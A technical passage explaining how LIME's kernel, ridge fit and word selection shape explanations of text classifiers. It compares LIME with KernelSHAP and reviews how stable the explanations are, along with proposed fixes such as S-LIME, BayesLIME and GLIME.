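To measure how far a perturbed text is from the original, the library computes the cosine distance between their vectors of zeros and ones. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors is the number of words they share, d − s, divided by the product of their lengths, √d and √(d − s). This simplifies to √(1 − s/d), and the distance is 1 minus that. The kernel turns the distance into a weight:

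ψ(s/d) = exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²))

The bandwidth ν sets how fast the weight falls. Its default is 0.25, which appears as 25 in the library because the code multiplies all distances by 100. With this bandwidth, the weights are:

| Share of words missing | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.0003 |

This is a loose definition of "local". In a long text, perturbations that have lost more than a quarter of the words carry just over half of the total weight. The model's response to the intact text with one word deleted therefore has only a small influence on the surrogate.

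The 2016 LIME paper defines the kernel as exp(−D²/σ²), without the library's factor of 2 in the denominator. Setting σ to 0.25 in the paper's formula squares the library's weights, so a text with half its words missing gets a weight of 0.25 instead of 0.50. An implementation based on the paper needs a σ of about 0.35 to match the library.

Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth, and they consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects.

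### Fitting the weights and choosing K words

Let yᵢ be the model's output for text i, and let zᵢⱼ be 1 if that text contains word j and 0 if it doesn't. The library looks for the intercept β₀ and the weights βⱼ that minimise

Σᵢ ψᵢ · (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼ zᵢⱼ)² + λ · Σⱼ βⱼ²

The first part is the weighted squared error. The second is a ridge penalty, which pulls the weights towards zero to keep them stable when data are scarce. The default is λ = 1. On a long text with the default kernel, this penalty shrinks the differences between the words' weights by about 0.2% with 5,000 texts, about 1% with 1,000, nearly a fifth with 50, and more than a third with 20. Mardaoui and Garreau saw smaller weights than their theory predicted when they used 50 texts, and they suspected the penalty was the cause. A smaller λ is therefore better when a few dozen carefully rewritten texts replace thousands of deletions.

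The paper and the library choose the K words differently. Ribeiro and colleagues described K-LASSO, which is based on the lasso, a regression that penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights and so forces many of them to exactly zero. If the penalty starts very high and gradually falls, words enter the regression one after another. K-LASSO selects K words this way, then refits their weights by ordinary least squares, without the penalty.

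The library can also select words with the lasso, but only if the user asks for it. The default setting, "auto", uses one of two other methods, depending on K:

| | K-LASSO (2016 paper) | Library, K of 6 or less | Library, K above 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Words that enter the lasso first | Add one word at a time, always the one that most improves the fit | Fit all words, keep those with the largest absolute weights |
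| Final fit | Least squares | Ridge, λ = 1 | Ridge, λ = 1 |

LIME's documentation gives the default K as 10, so a user who changes nothing gets the method in the last column. Asking for six words instead of seven switches to a different algorithm, so the six words may differ from the first six of the seven. Adding words one at a time is slower because it takes many regressions (1,785 for 300 distinct words and K = 6), although none requires another query to the model.

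Leaving words out of the surrogate also changes the weights of those that remain. If a model adds 0.02 to its output for each of 30 words, a surrogate with all 30 correctly gives each a weight of 0.02, but one limited to 10 words gives each about 0.05. When one of those 10 is present in a sample, more of the other 20 usually are too, so the regression attributes part of their effect to the included word. The inflation is worst when many small effects have the same sign, as they might in a long, enthusiastic review. If the omitted effects have mixed signs, they largely cancel.

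This affects a common way of reading the weights, which treats each one as the amount the probability would fall if its word were deleted. In a blog post in the library's repository, a classifier gave "atheism" a probability of 0.57. "Host" had a weight of 0.14 and "NNTP" had 0.12, so deleting both words should lower the probability to about 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, which matches the result reported in the post. In the example with 30 words, the same calculation would predict a fall of 0.05 for each deleted word when the true fall is 0.02.

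### A worked example: "not good"

Suppose a sentiment classifier reads "not good" and the three texts that deletions can produce from it. These are its probabilities for "Positive", with the weight that each text gets from the default kernel:

| Text | P(positive) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| not good | 0.10 | 1 |
| good | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| not | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| (empty) | 0.50 | 0.0003 |

Fitting a surrogate to these four texts, each used once and without a ridge penalty, gives different answers with and without the kernel:

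| Fit | "not" | "good" | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | −0.45 | +0.05 | 0.675 |
| Default kernel | −0.80 | −0.30 | 1.20 |

The weight of "good" changes sign because the word raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.90 without "not" but lowers it from 0.40 to 0.10 with "not". The fit with equal weights averages these effects, +0.40 and −0.30, to give +0.05. Under the default kernel, the empty text barely affects the fit, so the surrogate can match the other three texts almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.99. Its weight for "good" is then about −0.30, the word's effect when "not" is present. Its intercept, which is its prediction for the empty text, is 1.20, above the maximum possible probability of 1.

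Both weights can mislead. The −0.30 is accurate for this phrase, since deleting "good" would raise the probability from 0.10 to 0.40, but a reader could easily conclude that the model treats "good" as negative in general. The +0.05 makes "good" look nearly irrelevant, although the word shifts the output by at least 0.30 in either context.

The library would give a third answer, because it doesn't use each text once. It removes one word half of the time and both words the other half. Its 5,000 texts would include about 1,250 copies of "good", 1,250 copies of "not" and 2,500 empty texts, but only one copy of the original, "not good". The original then has so little influence on the fit that even the ridge penalty matters. The weights are about −0.36 for "not" and +0.14 for "good", with an intercept of 0.76. This surrogate predicts 0.54 for "not good", while the model outputs 0.10. A two-word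 text is an extreme case. In longer texts, many perturbations lack only a word or two, so the surrogate fits the original more closely.

If each variant enters the fit once, the weight of "good" changes sign at a bandwidth of about 0.98, roughly four times the default. Mardaoui and Garreau found a sign change much closer to the default in a real explanation, where the word "came" had a negative weight at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* that people commonly read LIME's coefficients as approximate local marginal effects, and that what counts as local depends on the perturbations and their weights. An explanation that doesn't report its bandwidth is therefore incomplete.

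Changing the bandwidth can also reveal interactions between words. If a model's output is a sum of separate contributions from the words, and the surrogate includes every word, the fit recovers the same weights at any bandwidth. A user can therefore refit the surrogate at half and double the default bandwidth, which requires no new queries. If a word's weight changes by much more than the sampling noise, the word interacts with others.

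### What the weights converge to

As the number of perturbed texts grows, the random variation disappears and the weights settle at fixed values. Mardaoui and Garreau derived these values exactly, although the number of texts that their theorem requires is far beyond anything anyone could run. The general formula is long, but it becomes simple for a long text and a very large bandwidth, where all perturbations count equally. The weight of word j is then approximately

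βⱼ ≈ 3 · (E[f | word j present] − average over all words k of E[f | word k present])

Here E[f | word j present] is the model's average output over the perturbed texts that still contain word j. A word gets a high weight if the average output is higher when that word is present than when a typical word is present. The paper's main text leaves out the factor of 3, but its supplement includes it.

A simple model shows why the formula needs both the comparison and the factor of 3. Suppose the output is 1 if the text contains "superb" and 0 otherwise. When "superb" is present, the average output is 1. Samples that keep one word tend to keep others, so when some other word is present, "superb" is also present two thirds of the time and the average output is 2/3. Multiplying the difference of 1/3 by 3 gives "superb" the correct weight of 1. The other words, which would all look important without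 the comparison, get a weight of 0 apart from a small error that vanishes as the text gets longer.

Mardaoui and Garreau also examined linear models on TF-IDF features, which were standard in text classification before transformers. TF-IDF gives each word a value φⱼ that is high if the word is frequent in the document but rare in the collection it comes from. The values are then scaled so that their squares sum to 1. If the model's output is Σ λⱼφⱼ, where λⱼ is the model's coefficient for word j, LIME's weight for the word is approximately

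βⱼ ≈ 1.36 · λⱼ · φⱼ

This is the word's actual contribution to the output, λⱼφⱼ, times a constant. The constant exceeds 1 because the values are scaled to a fixed total, so deleting some words raises φⱼ for those that remain. When word j remains, deletions remove about a third of the total on average, which multiplies φⱼ by about 1/√(2/3) = 1.22. When another given word also remains, deletions remove about a quarter, and the factor is about 1.15. The constant is 3 × 1.22 − 2 × 1.15 = 1.36.

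The approximation assumes that no single word dominates the document and that the bandwidth is large. It still matched 100 runs of LIME on a Yelp review at the default bandwidth, but it overestimated the weights at a bandwidth of 0.05. For these models, LIME ranks the words correctly, but its weights are about a third larger than the words' contributions. The models are an easy test for LIME because they compute a weighted sum of word frequencies, which a transformer doesn't do.

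### Phrases that work only as a whole

LIME's explanations are linear in the model, so adding up the explanations of simple models gives those of more complicated ones. One useful simple model is a classifier that outputs 1 if a review contains all p words of a phrase such as "two thumbs up", and 0 otherwise.

Take a word j from the phrase and an unrelated word k. A least-squares fit has one equation for each word. Subtracting the equation for k from the one for j removes everything the two have in common and leaves

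βⱼ − βₖ = (E[zⱼ f] − E[zₖ f]) / (E[zⱼ] − E[zⱼ zₖ])

where zⱼ is 1 if word j is present. At a very large bandwidth, all these quantities are survival probabilities:

- E[zⱼ f] is the probability that the p words of the phrase survive, about 1/(p + 1).
- E[zₖ f] is the probability that these p words and k survive, about 1/(p + 2).
- The denominator is about 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

The result is

βⱼ − βₖ = 6 / ((p + 1)(p + 2))

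This is exact for a text of any length because the small corrections cancel. The coefficient of each word in the phrase therefore exceeds those of the unrelated words by 1 for p = 1, by 0.5 for p = 2 and by 0.3 for p = 3. Mardaoui and Garreau's version of the difference has a plus sign where their own formulas require a minus, but this matters little in long texts.

Each word in a three-word phrase thus gets less than a third of the weight that a single word with the same effect would get, even though deleting any one of the three changes the output just as much. In a ten-word phrase, each word's weight would exceed the weights of unrelated words by only 0.045. In a list of K words, "superb" would rank well above "two", "thumbs" and "up", and a long phrase might not appear at all.

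A smaller bandwidth reduces this effect because fewer of the heavily weighted texts are missing several words of the phrase. With the default kernel and a long text, the values for two and three words are about 0.63 and 0.43, and both approach 1 as the bandwidth approaches zero.

The unrelated words get weights close to zero, but not exactly zero. In a ten-word text with a two-word phrase, each of the other eight words gets a weight of about −0.01 at a very large bandwidth, although the model ignores them. For the tabular version of LIME, Garreau and von Luxburg proved that features the model doesn't use get a weight of exactly zero. Mardaoui and Garreau could not prove this for text, and the example shows that it is false there.

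Any function of which words are present can be written as a sum of such all-or-nothing products. The classifier in the worked example is

0.50 + 0.40 · good − 0.10 · not − 0.70 · good · not

where each word stands for 1 if it is present and 0 if it isn't. The last term is the interaction. The fit with equal weights gives half of it to each word, so "good" gets 0.40 − 0.35 = 0.05. With the default kernel, each word gets nearly all of it, and "good" gets 0.40 − 0.70 = −0.30. The bandwidth therefore determines how much of an interaction enters the weight of each word involved.

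Mardaoui and Garreau tested the theory on a small decision tree that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". As a sum of products, the tree is

food + about · everything − food · about · everything

At a very large bandwidth, the weight of "food" exceeds the weights of the unrelated words by 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and the weights of the other two words exceed them by 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The two researchers ran LIME 100 times on a review with 35 distinct words, and the weights agreed with the exact values their theory gives for the default bandwidth. They describe the result as satisfying because the words the tree uses stand out from the rest. But the review contained "food", so deleting "about" would not have changed the output. "About" has a positive weight only because it matters in perturbed texts that have lost "food".

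### KernelSHAP, the same regression with another kernel

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP and showed that LIME's regression can compute Shapley values if its kernel is changed. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. For a text, suppose the words are added one at a time to an empty input. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that word is added, taken over all possible orders. In the worked example, "good" changes the output by 0.40 if it is added first and by −0.30 if it is added after "not", so its value is 0.05. "Not" changes the output by −0.10 if it is added first and by −0.80 if it is added after "good", so its value is −0.45.

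Lundberg and Lee's method, KernelSHAP, obtains these values from a weighted least-squares fit. A text that still has k of its d words gets the weight

(d − 1) / (C(d, k) · k · (d − k))

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of d. For the empty text and the original, the weight is infinite, which means that the surrogate must match the model exactly on both. The intercept is then the output for the empty text, and the words' weights add up to the difference between the two outputs. In the example, 0.50 + 0.05 − 0.45 = 0.10, which is the model's output for "not good". The equal-weight surrogate has the same two word weights, a coincidence that occurs because there are only two words. Its intercept is 0.675, so it predicts 0.275.

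KernelSHAP removes the need to choose a bandwidth, and its weights have properties that LIME's lack. Wang and colleagues name two, local accuracy and consistency, that account for much of its appeal. Local accuracy is like completeness in Integrated Gradients, but with a reference value instead of the output for the baseline. Wang and colleagues describe this value as the average prediction over the dataset, but for text it is often the output for an empty or fully masked input. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature becomes more important, the feature's weight doesn't fall.

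For an all-or-nothing phrase of p words, KernelSHAP has the benefit of giving each word exactly 1/p and every unrelated word exactly zero. The phrase's weights therefore total 1 whatever its length. With three words, KernelSHAP gives each word 0.33, while LIME gives each 0.30 at a very large bandwidth and 0.43 with its default kernel.

These properties require a much less local fit. The next table compares the total weight of all texts that lack a given number of words, for a text of 20 words, scaled so that texts lacking one word have a total of 1:

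| Words missing | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, default kernel | 1 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| KernelSHAP | 1 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 1 |

KernelSHAP gives texts with only one word left as much weight as texts with only one word missing. One-word texts are among the strangest inputs for a transformer trained on full sentences, so Hase and colleagues' objection to out-of-distribution perturbations applies more strongly here. The empty text matters even more, because KernelSHAP measures the words' effects in every explanation relative to the model's output for that text. If that output depends mostly on the random seed, so does the total effect divided among the words.

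Exact Shapley values also require the output for all 2^d variants of a text, so KernelSHAP has to estimate them from a sample for anything longer than a short sentence. The explanation is generally not sparse either, because most words that affect the model at all get some weight. If the user shows only the top ten words, the visible weights no longer add up to the prediction.

Even when the weights add up to the correct total, each one may not predict the effect of deleting its word. The Shapley value of "good" is +0.05, but deleting the word from "not good" raises the probability by 0.30. LIME's default kernel, with each variant used once, gives "good" a weight of −0.30, which predicts this change correctly. Deleting both words raises the probability by 0.40, as the Shapley values imply, while LIME's weights imply a rise of 1.10. A small bandwidth is therefore better for predicting the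 effect of a small edit, and KernelSHAP is better for dividing the whole prediction among the words.

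## Checking that the explanation is stable

Two runs of LIME on the same text with the same settings usually give slightly different explanations, because each run draws its own random set of perturbed texts. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) calls LIME unstable by design for this reason. Someone who runs it once can't tell whether the third word in the explanation would still be there with another random seed. The seed is one of four things that can change the explanation.

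### Four sources of instability

Random sampling shows up when a user changes the seed and nothing else. Every weight then moves a little, and the movement shrinks with the square root of the number of perturbed texts. The noise comes from the surrogate's errors. If a model's output were an exact weighted sum of the words, almost any sample of perturbed texts would give the same weights. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, likewise note that LIME can be stable on linear models but is not always stable on non-linear ones. For a long text and the library's default sampling and kernel, the standard deviation of a word's weight between runs is approximately

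2.9 · σ / √n

where σ is the typical size of the surrogate's errors and n is the number of perturbed texts. This assumes that the errors are about as large for lightly damaged texts as for heavily damaged ones. With errors of 0.15, the noise is 0.006 for 5,000 texts and 0.019 for 500.

Every run uses the same bandwidth, so changing the seed can't reveal its effect. A user has to refit the surrogate to the saved outputs at other bandwidths to see it. The weights then shift in a consistent direction whatever the seed, and a few may change sign, as the weight of "came" did in Mardaoui and Garreau's example. More sampling makes the estimated weights more precise, but they still depend on an arbitrary choice of bandwidth.

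Selecting K words adds instability when several words have similar weights. The weights hardly change between runs, but the last words on the list do. Suppose the tenth and eleventh words in a long review have true weights that differ by 0.002, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.006. The wrong word then takes tenth place in about 41% of runs. Reducing this to 5% would take about 250,000 perturbed texts. If LIME adds words one at a time, an early swap can also affect later choices, since each added word changes how much the remaining words can improve the fit.

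The fourth source of instability is small changes to the input that keep its meaning. Replacing "film" with "movie" may leave the prediction unchanged but rearrange the explanation's list of words. To detect this, a user has to compare the change in the explanation with the change that a new random seed produces on the unedited text. Even a much larger change may not be caused by LIME, because the model may process the two wordings differently. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, proved lower bounds on how consistently SHAP and several other methods explain similar inputs. The bounds depend on how smooth the model is.

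### How many perturbed texts the theory requires

Mardaoui and Garreau also proved how many perturbed texts are enough to bring LIME's weights close to their limiting values. Take a text with d distinct words, a bandwidth ν, and a model whose output is at most M in size (1 for a probability). With probability at least 1 − η, the weights from one run lie within a distance ε of their limits if n exceeds a constant times

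max(M² · d⁹ · e^(10/ν²), M · d⁵ · e^(5/ν²)) · log(8d/η) / ε²

At the default bandwidth of 0.25, 10/ν² is 160, and e^160 is about 3 × 10^69. A text with 30 distinct words adds a factor of 2 × 10^13. For ε = 0.1 and η = 0.05, the bound is about 5 × 10^85 perturbed texts, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A wider bandwidth lowers the bound, but at ν = 1 it is still about 4 × 10^20.

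These numbers are sufficient but far larger than necessary. By the approximation given earlier, about 550 texts would reduce the typical combined error in all 30 weights to 0.1 if the surrogate's own errors are around 0.15. Mardaoui and Garreau acknowledge that their result becomes weak when a text has many words or the bandwidth is small. In the corresponding theorem for images, from Garreau and Mardaoui's *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021), the main factors are instead d⁷ · e^(4/ν²). At a bandwidth of 0.25, the exponential alone is about 6 × 10^27. Users can't choose a sample size from either theorem, so they have to measure stability on the text they want to explain.

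### Measuring stability

The following procedure separates the four sources:

1. Explain the text ten times with ten different seeds and keep everything else fixed. Save the weights of all the words, including those outside the top K.
2. For each of the 45 pairs of runs, compare the two top-K lists.
3. For each word, compute the mean and standard deviation of its ten weights.
4. Refit the saved outputs at half and double the bandwidth, and see which weights move by more than the standard deviations from step 3.
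5. Explain a few rewordings that keep the meaning and the predicted probability. Compare their lists with the original's, using the result of step 2 as the baseline.

At the default settings, the first step takes 50,000 queries. Someone who pays per query can use a single run to estimate the sampling noise with the bootstrap, which involves repeatedly drawing 5,000 of the saved outputs at random with replacement and refitting the surrogate.

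Here is a small invented example with three runs and K = 3, for the review "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb and the music lovely":

| Word | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.010 |
| thin | −0.21 | −0.24 | −0.21 | −0.22 | 0.017 |
| lovely | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.017 |
| music | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.010 |

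The top three words are "superb", "thin" and "lovely" in runs 1 and 3, but "music" replaces "lovely" in run 2. The Jaccard index of two lists is the number of words they share divided by the number of distinct words in the two lists combined. It is 2/4 = 0.5 for runs 1 and 2 and for runs 2 and 3, and 1 for runs 1 and 3, so the average over the three pairs is 0.67.

The standard deviations show that this isn't a serious problem, although it looks like one. The gap between "lovely" and "music" averages 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.026, which is too variable to rank the two words, so an honest explanation would report them as tied. It would take about 28 runs to bring the standard error of the gap down to 0.005, half the average gap.

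The Jaccard index ignores order. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, prefer rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of the list. Let A_i be the share of words that two lists have in common among their first i words. For lists of length K, a simple version is

(A₁ + p · A₂ + … + p^(K−1) · A_K) / (1 + p + … + p^(K−1))

where a smaller p puts more emphasis on the first places. With p = 0.8, runs 1 and 2 score 0.91, because they agree on the first two words. If the lists had instead been "superb, thin, lovely" and "music, thin, lovely", the score would have been 0.34, while the Jaccard index would still be 0.5.

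Another measure is the cosine similarity between the two sets of weights, which *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) used on tabular data. For runs 1 and 2 it is 0.99, because the largest weights dominate it. The same two explanations can therefore look almost identical or only half alike, depending on the measure, so a stability score means little unless the measure and the value of K are given.

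Short texts need extra care because their lists overlap by chance. If two lists each contain five words picked at random from a seven-word text, their average Jaccard index is 0.57.

### Small changes to images and tables

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, searched near each input for the point at which the explanation changed most relative to the input. If E(x) is the vector of scores for input x, their measure is

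max ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

over all x′ within a small distance of x. A high value means that a slight change to the input can transform the explanation. The two researchers applied it to LIME and SHAP on standard tabular datasets. On 100 images of handwritten digits, they also tested five other methods, including plain gradients, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients. They found all the methods sensitive to tiny changes, LIME most of all, and concluded that perturbation-based methods are more prone to instability than gradient-based ones. They gave the search only 40 evaluations for LIME and SHAP and 200 for the others, so the comparison may even understate the difference.

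The measure has two weaknesses. It depends on the scale of the scores, so doubling all of a method's scores doubles its measured instability. And unless the seed is fixed, it counts LIME's sampling noise as sensitivity to the input. If a rerun alone changes the explanation by 0.05 and the two inputs differ by 0.01, the ratio is 5 even if the change of input had no effect.

Gradient explanations can be unstable too. When Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola slightly altered a photograph of a dog, the predicted probability of "bull mastiff" only changed from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the gradient explanation looked completely different. A theoretical result also suggests that the difference in stability between perturbation and gradient methods isn't inherent. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves the same bound on sensitivity for SmoothGrad,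 which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and for C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous inputs. The bound grows with the model's steepest gradient and falls as the noise gets wider. It doesn't cover LIME for text, because deleting words is not a continuous change.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also say that whether an explanation should be stable when the model isn't depends on what the explanation is for. Someone debugging a model may want to see every erratic influence on the output, while someone using the model to learn about its subject needs the influences that persist from one input to the next.

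### Text classifiers

Burger and colleagues tested LIME on three transformers, BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. They fine-tuned each on film reviews (IMDB, 230 tokens on average), descriptions of symptoms (S2D, 29 tokens, 21 possible diagnoses) and sentences labelled for gender bias (GB, 11 tokens). They used ELI5's version of LIME, which uses a different surrogate from the LIME library, so the exact figures may differ for that library.

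Burger and colleagues began by changing only the number of perturbed texts, from 1,000 up to 7,000, and compared each resulting explanation with one built from 5,000. The average similarity was 84.0% for symptoms, 82.0% for gender bias and 71.5% for film reviews. Long texts probably do worst because they contain many words with small, similar weights. For the reviews, small changes in the number of texts made a substantial difference below about 4,000. Burger and colleagues therefore criticise an earlier study by Sinha and colleagues, which exaggerated LIME's instability by using only 500 texts.

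They then replaced up to a tenth of the words, or up to three words in short texts, with words of similar meaning. The predicted class had to stay the same, and in the targeted version of the experiment the edits spared the words at the top of the original list. The next table gives the share of the top K words that remained in the top K, averaged here over the three classifiers:

| Dataset | K | New seed, same text | Random replacements | Replacements chosen to change the list |
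|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 5 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| S2D | 3 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| GB | 2 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

On the two datasets with longer texts, most of the instability occurs even when the text is unchanged. Changing only the random seed removes about 17% of the explanation's top words, random word replacements remove about 19%, and the most damaging replacements that Burger and colleagues found remove fewer than 30%. The gender-bias sentences are more sensitive to editing, but three replacements change over a quarter of an 11-word sentence, so this is not a small edit.

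Some shifts are much larger than these averages. In a description of a patient's symptoms, changing "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently" moved the word "joint" in "joint pain" from third place to eleventh in the explanation. The model's diagnosis, peptic ulcers, stayed the same. To find out whether the model or LIME caused such a shift, a user can delete "joint" from both versions. If the output changes by the same amount each time, the model relies on the word equally in both versions, and the shift comes from LIME.

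Any search for damaging edits can miss the worst ones, so the last column gives only a lower bound on the instability. Later work has looked for better search methods. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) gives an example in which two rewordings of a text scored only 26.5% and 28.9% for similarity.

### Remedies and their costs

Researchers have proposed many variants of LIME to deal with instability, but have tested them mostly on tabular data or images. Of the methods discussed below, only GLIME's paper includes an experiment on text.

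*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) proposed two indices that detect instability but don't reduce it. The Variables Stability Index is the average share of the K features that two runs have in common. In the example with "lovely" and "music", it is (2/3 + 1 + 2/3) / 3 = 0.78. The Coefficients Stability Index puts a 95% confidence interval around each weight and counts how often the intervals from two runs overlap. Ten repeats on a credit-scoring model took about ten seconds on a laptop. Visani and colleagues say the indices also work for text if the surrogate is a ridge regression, which is the default in the LIME library.

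The Coefficients Stability Index can be high even when the weights vary a lot between runs. If the confidence intervals are correct, two of them overlap about 99.4% of the time however wide they are, so runs with 100 perturbed texts can score as well as runs with 10,000. A low value shows that the weights vary more than the intervals allow for. The standard deviations show how much the weights vary.

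*OptiLIME* (2020), by three of the same researchers, uses the indices to choose the bandwidth. A wide bandwidth tends to give more stable weights but a worse local fit, so the method looks for the most stable setting with an acceptable fit, measured by R². This requires computing many explanations to get one. It also replaces one arbitrary choice with another, because the most stable neighbourhood may not be the one the user wants to know about.

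#### Sampling until the order is clear

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, let a statistical test decide how many perturbations to draw. Their method adds features one at a time, always choosing the one that correlates most strongly with what the surrogate has not yet explained. Before accepting a feature, it compares the best candidate's correlation ĉ₁ with the runner-up's, ĉ₂, and requires

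ĉ₁ − ĉ₂ > Z · √(2V/n)

Here V/n is the variance of the difference, and Z is 1.645 for a confidence level of 95%. The factor of 2 accounts for the noise in a fresh run, since the test checks whether a fresh run would produce the same order. If the difference is too small, the method calculates how many samples it would need to reach the required value and starts again. For example, if 1,000 samples give a test statistic of 0.8 when 1.645 is required, the method calculates that it needs 1,000 · (1.645/0.8)² ≈ 4,200 samples.

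Zhou and colleagues explained a recurrent neural network's predictions of sepsis from 600 input values per patient. For one patient, they ran each method 20 times and compared the top five features. LIME's average Jaccard index was 0.26 and S-LIME's was 1. However, LIME used 1,000 perturbations per run while S-LIME could use up to 100,000, and they did not report how LIME performs with 100,000. S-LIME needs an upper limit because no number of perturbations can separate two features that matter equally. When it reaches the limit, it stops testing and orders such features arbitrarily.

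#### Intervals around the weights

*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) introduced BayesLIME, which reports a credible interval around each weight. The method treats the model's output as a weighted sum plus random error and allows larger errors for perturbations far from the original. Its weights are the same as LIME's, and a formula gives the intervals, so they need no extra queries. When the intervals for two words overlap heavily, the ranking of those words is uncertain.

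Slack and colleagues computed 95% intervals from 100 perturbations. These intervals contained the weights that LIME gave with 10,000 perturbations in 91.4 to 97.2% of cases, depending on the dataset. By Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's measure, BayesLIME and a similar version of SHAP were on average 53% more stable than the original methods on tables and images. Part of this gain comes from querying the model on the perturbations for which the surrogate's predictions are least certain.

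The method can also predict how many more perturbations an explanation needs after a first batch of S:

G = 4s² / (π̄ · (W/z)²) − S

In this formula, s² is the average weighted squared error, π̄ is the average kernel weight, W is the acceptable margin on either side of a feature's weight, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. (Slack and colleagues call W the width of the interval, but they use it as half the width in their derivation.) With S = 200, s² = 0.01, π̄ = 0.5 and W = 0.02, the formula gives about 570 more samples. The 4 comes from assuming that each feature is present or absent by an independent coin toss. LIME samples text differently, and with its default sampler and kernel the constant is about 8, so the total number of samples needed, including the first S, is roughly double.

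#### Removing the randomness

*DLIME* (Zafar and Khan, 2019) replaces the random perturbations with real examples. It groups the training data into clusters, finds the cluster that best matches the input, and fits a linear regression to its members. The result is the same every time, but the user needs the training data, and Visani and colleagues point out that the approximation may be bad where few training points lie nearby. DLIME was designed for medical tables, in which every patient has the same features. It has no obvious equivalent for text, since two film reviews, for example, may share few words.

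For a text of up to twelve distinct words, a simpler deterministic method is to query the model on every combination of those words and weight each combination by the kernel and by the probability that LIME would have drawn it. This gives the weights LIME would approach with more and more samples, without the sampling noise. Fixing the seed also makes an explanation reproducible, which helps with record-keeping, but the choice of seed is still arbitrary.

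#### Drawing better samples

LIME gives almost no weight to some of the perturbations it draws. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) instead draws each perturbation with a probability proportional to its weight, then weights them all equally in the fit. With enough samples, both procedures converge to the same explanation, but GLIME wastes fewer queries. On 100 ImageNet photographs, LIME's top 20 image patches had a Jaccard index of about 0.4 across ten seeds, even with more than 2,000 samples. Tan and colleagues report that GLIME gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 samples.

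That improvement depends on the kernel. With the distance measure Tan and colleagues used, an image missing 10 of its 20 patches gets a weight of about 10^−70, so the ridge penalty overwhelms the data. The LIME library's default text kernel gives a weight of 0.50 to a text missing half its words. If the surrogate's errors are about equally large everywhere, sampling by weight would reduce the number of perturbations needed for a long text by only about a quarter. A user can get the same benefit by running LIME with a third more samples.

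Tan and colleagues also explained 100 IMDB reviews classified by DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. GLIME was more stable than LIME at every bandwidth and sample size, especially at small bandwidths. LIME's R² was close to zero at a bandwidth of 0.25, which suggests that they used the steep kernel here too, so the result may be weak evidence of LIME's default behaviour on text.

### Stable but wrong

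An explanation method can be perfectly stable without reflecting the model's behavior, and something close to this may have happened in one of GLIME's own tests. According to Tan and colleagues' formula, the basic version of GLIME keeps each image patch with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)), where σ is the bandwidth. At a bandwidth of 0.25, this probability is 0.9999999. For an image with 40 patches, the chance that any of 1,024 samples removes a patch is about 0.5%, and a surrogate fitted only to the intact image can't show which patches matter. Yet the reported Jaccard index for this setting is 0.998, compared with 0.661 at a bandwidth of 5, where the samples do differ. If the code follows the formula, the explanations at 0.25 are stable because almost every run fits the surrogate to identical copies of the intact image.

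BayesLIME's credible intervals have the same limitation. With more perturbations, they narrow toward the weight that LIME would give with unlimited samples, whether or not that weight reflects what the model relies on.

A less stable method can still be more accurate. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compares LIME, SHAP and a third method, LPI, on logistic regression and naive Bayes, which are simple enough that the correct weights are known. LIME appeared the least robust of the three, but its weights were the closest to the correct ones.

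## Checking how well a weighted sum fits a transformer

A surrogate can come out the same in every run and still imitate the model badly. Local fit is easier to check than faithfulness, because it only takes some extra queries. The usual measure is R²:

R² = 1 − Σ πᵢ · (f(zᵢ) − g(zᵢ))² / Σ πᵢ · (f(zᵢ) − f̄)²

Here f(zᵢ) is the model's output for perturbed text i, g(zᵢ) is the surrogate's prediction, πᵢ is the text's kernel weight, and f̄ is the weighted average of the model's outputs. An R² of 1 is a perfect match, and an R² of 0 means the surrogate does no better than a constant. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos point out that R² can also be negative, which means a constant would do better. Setting every πᵢ to 1 gives the unweighted version.

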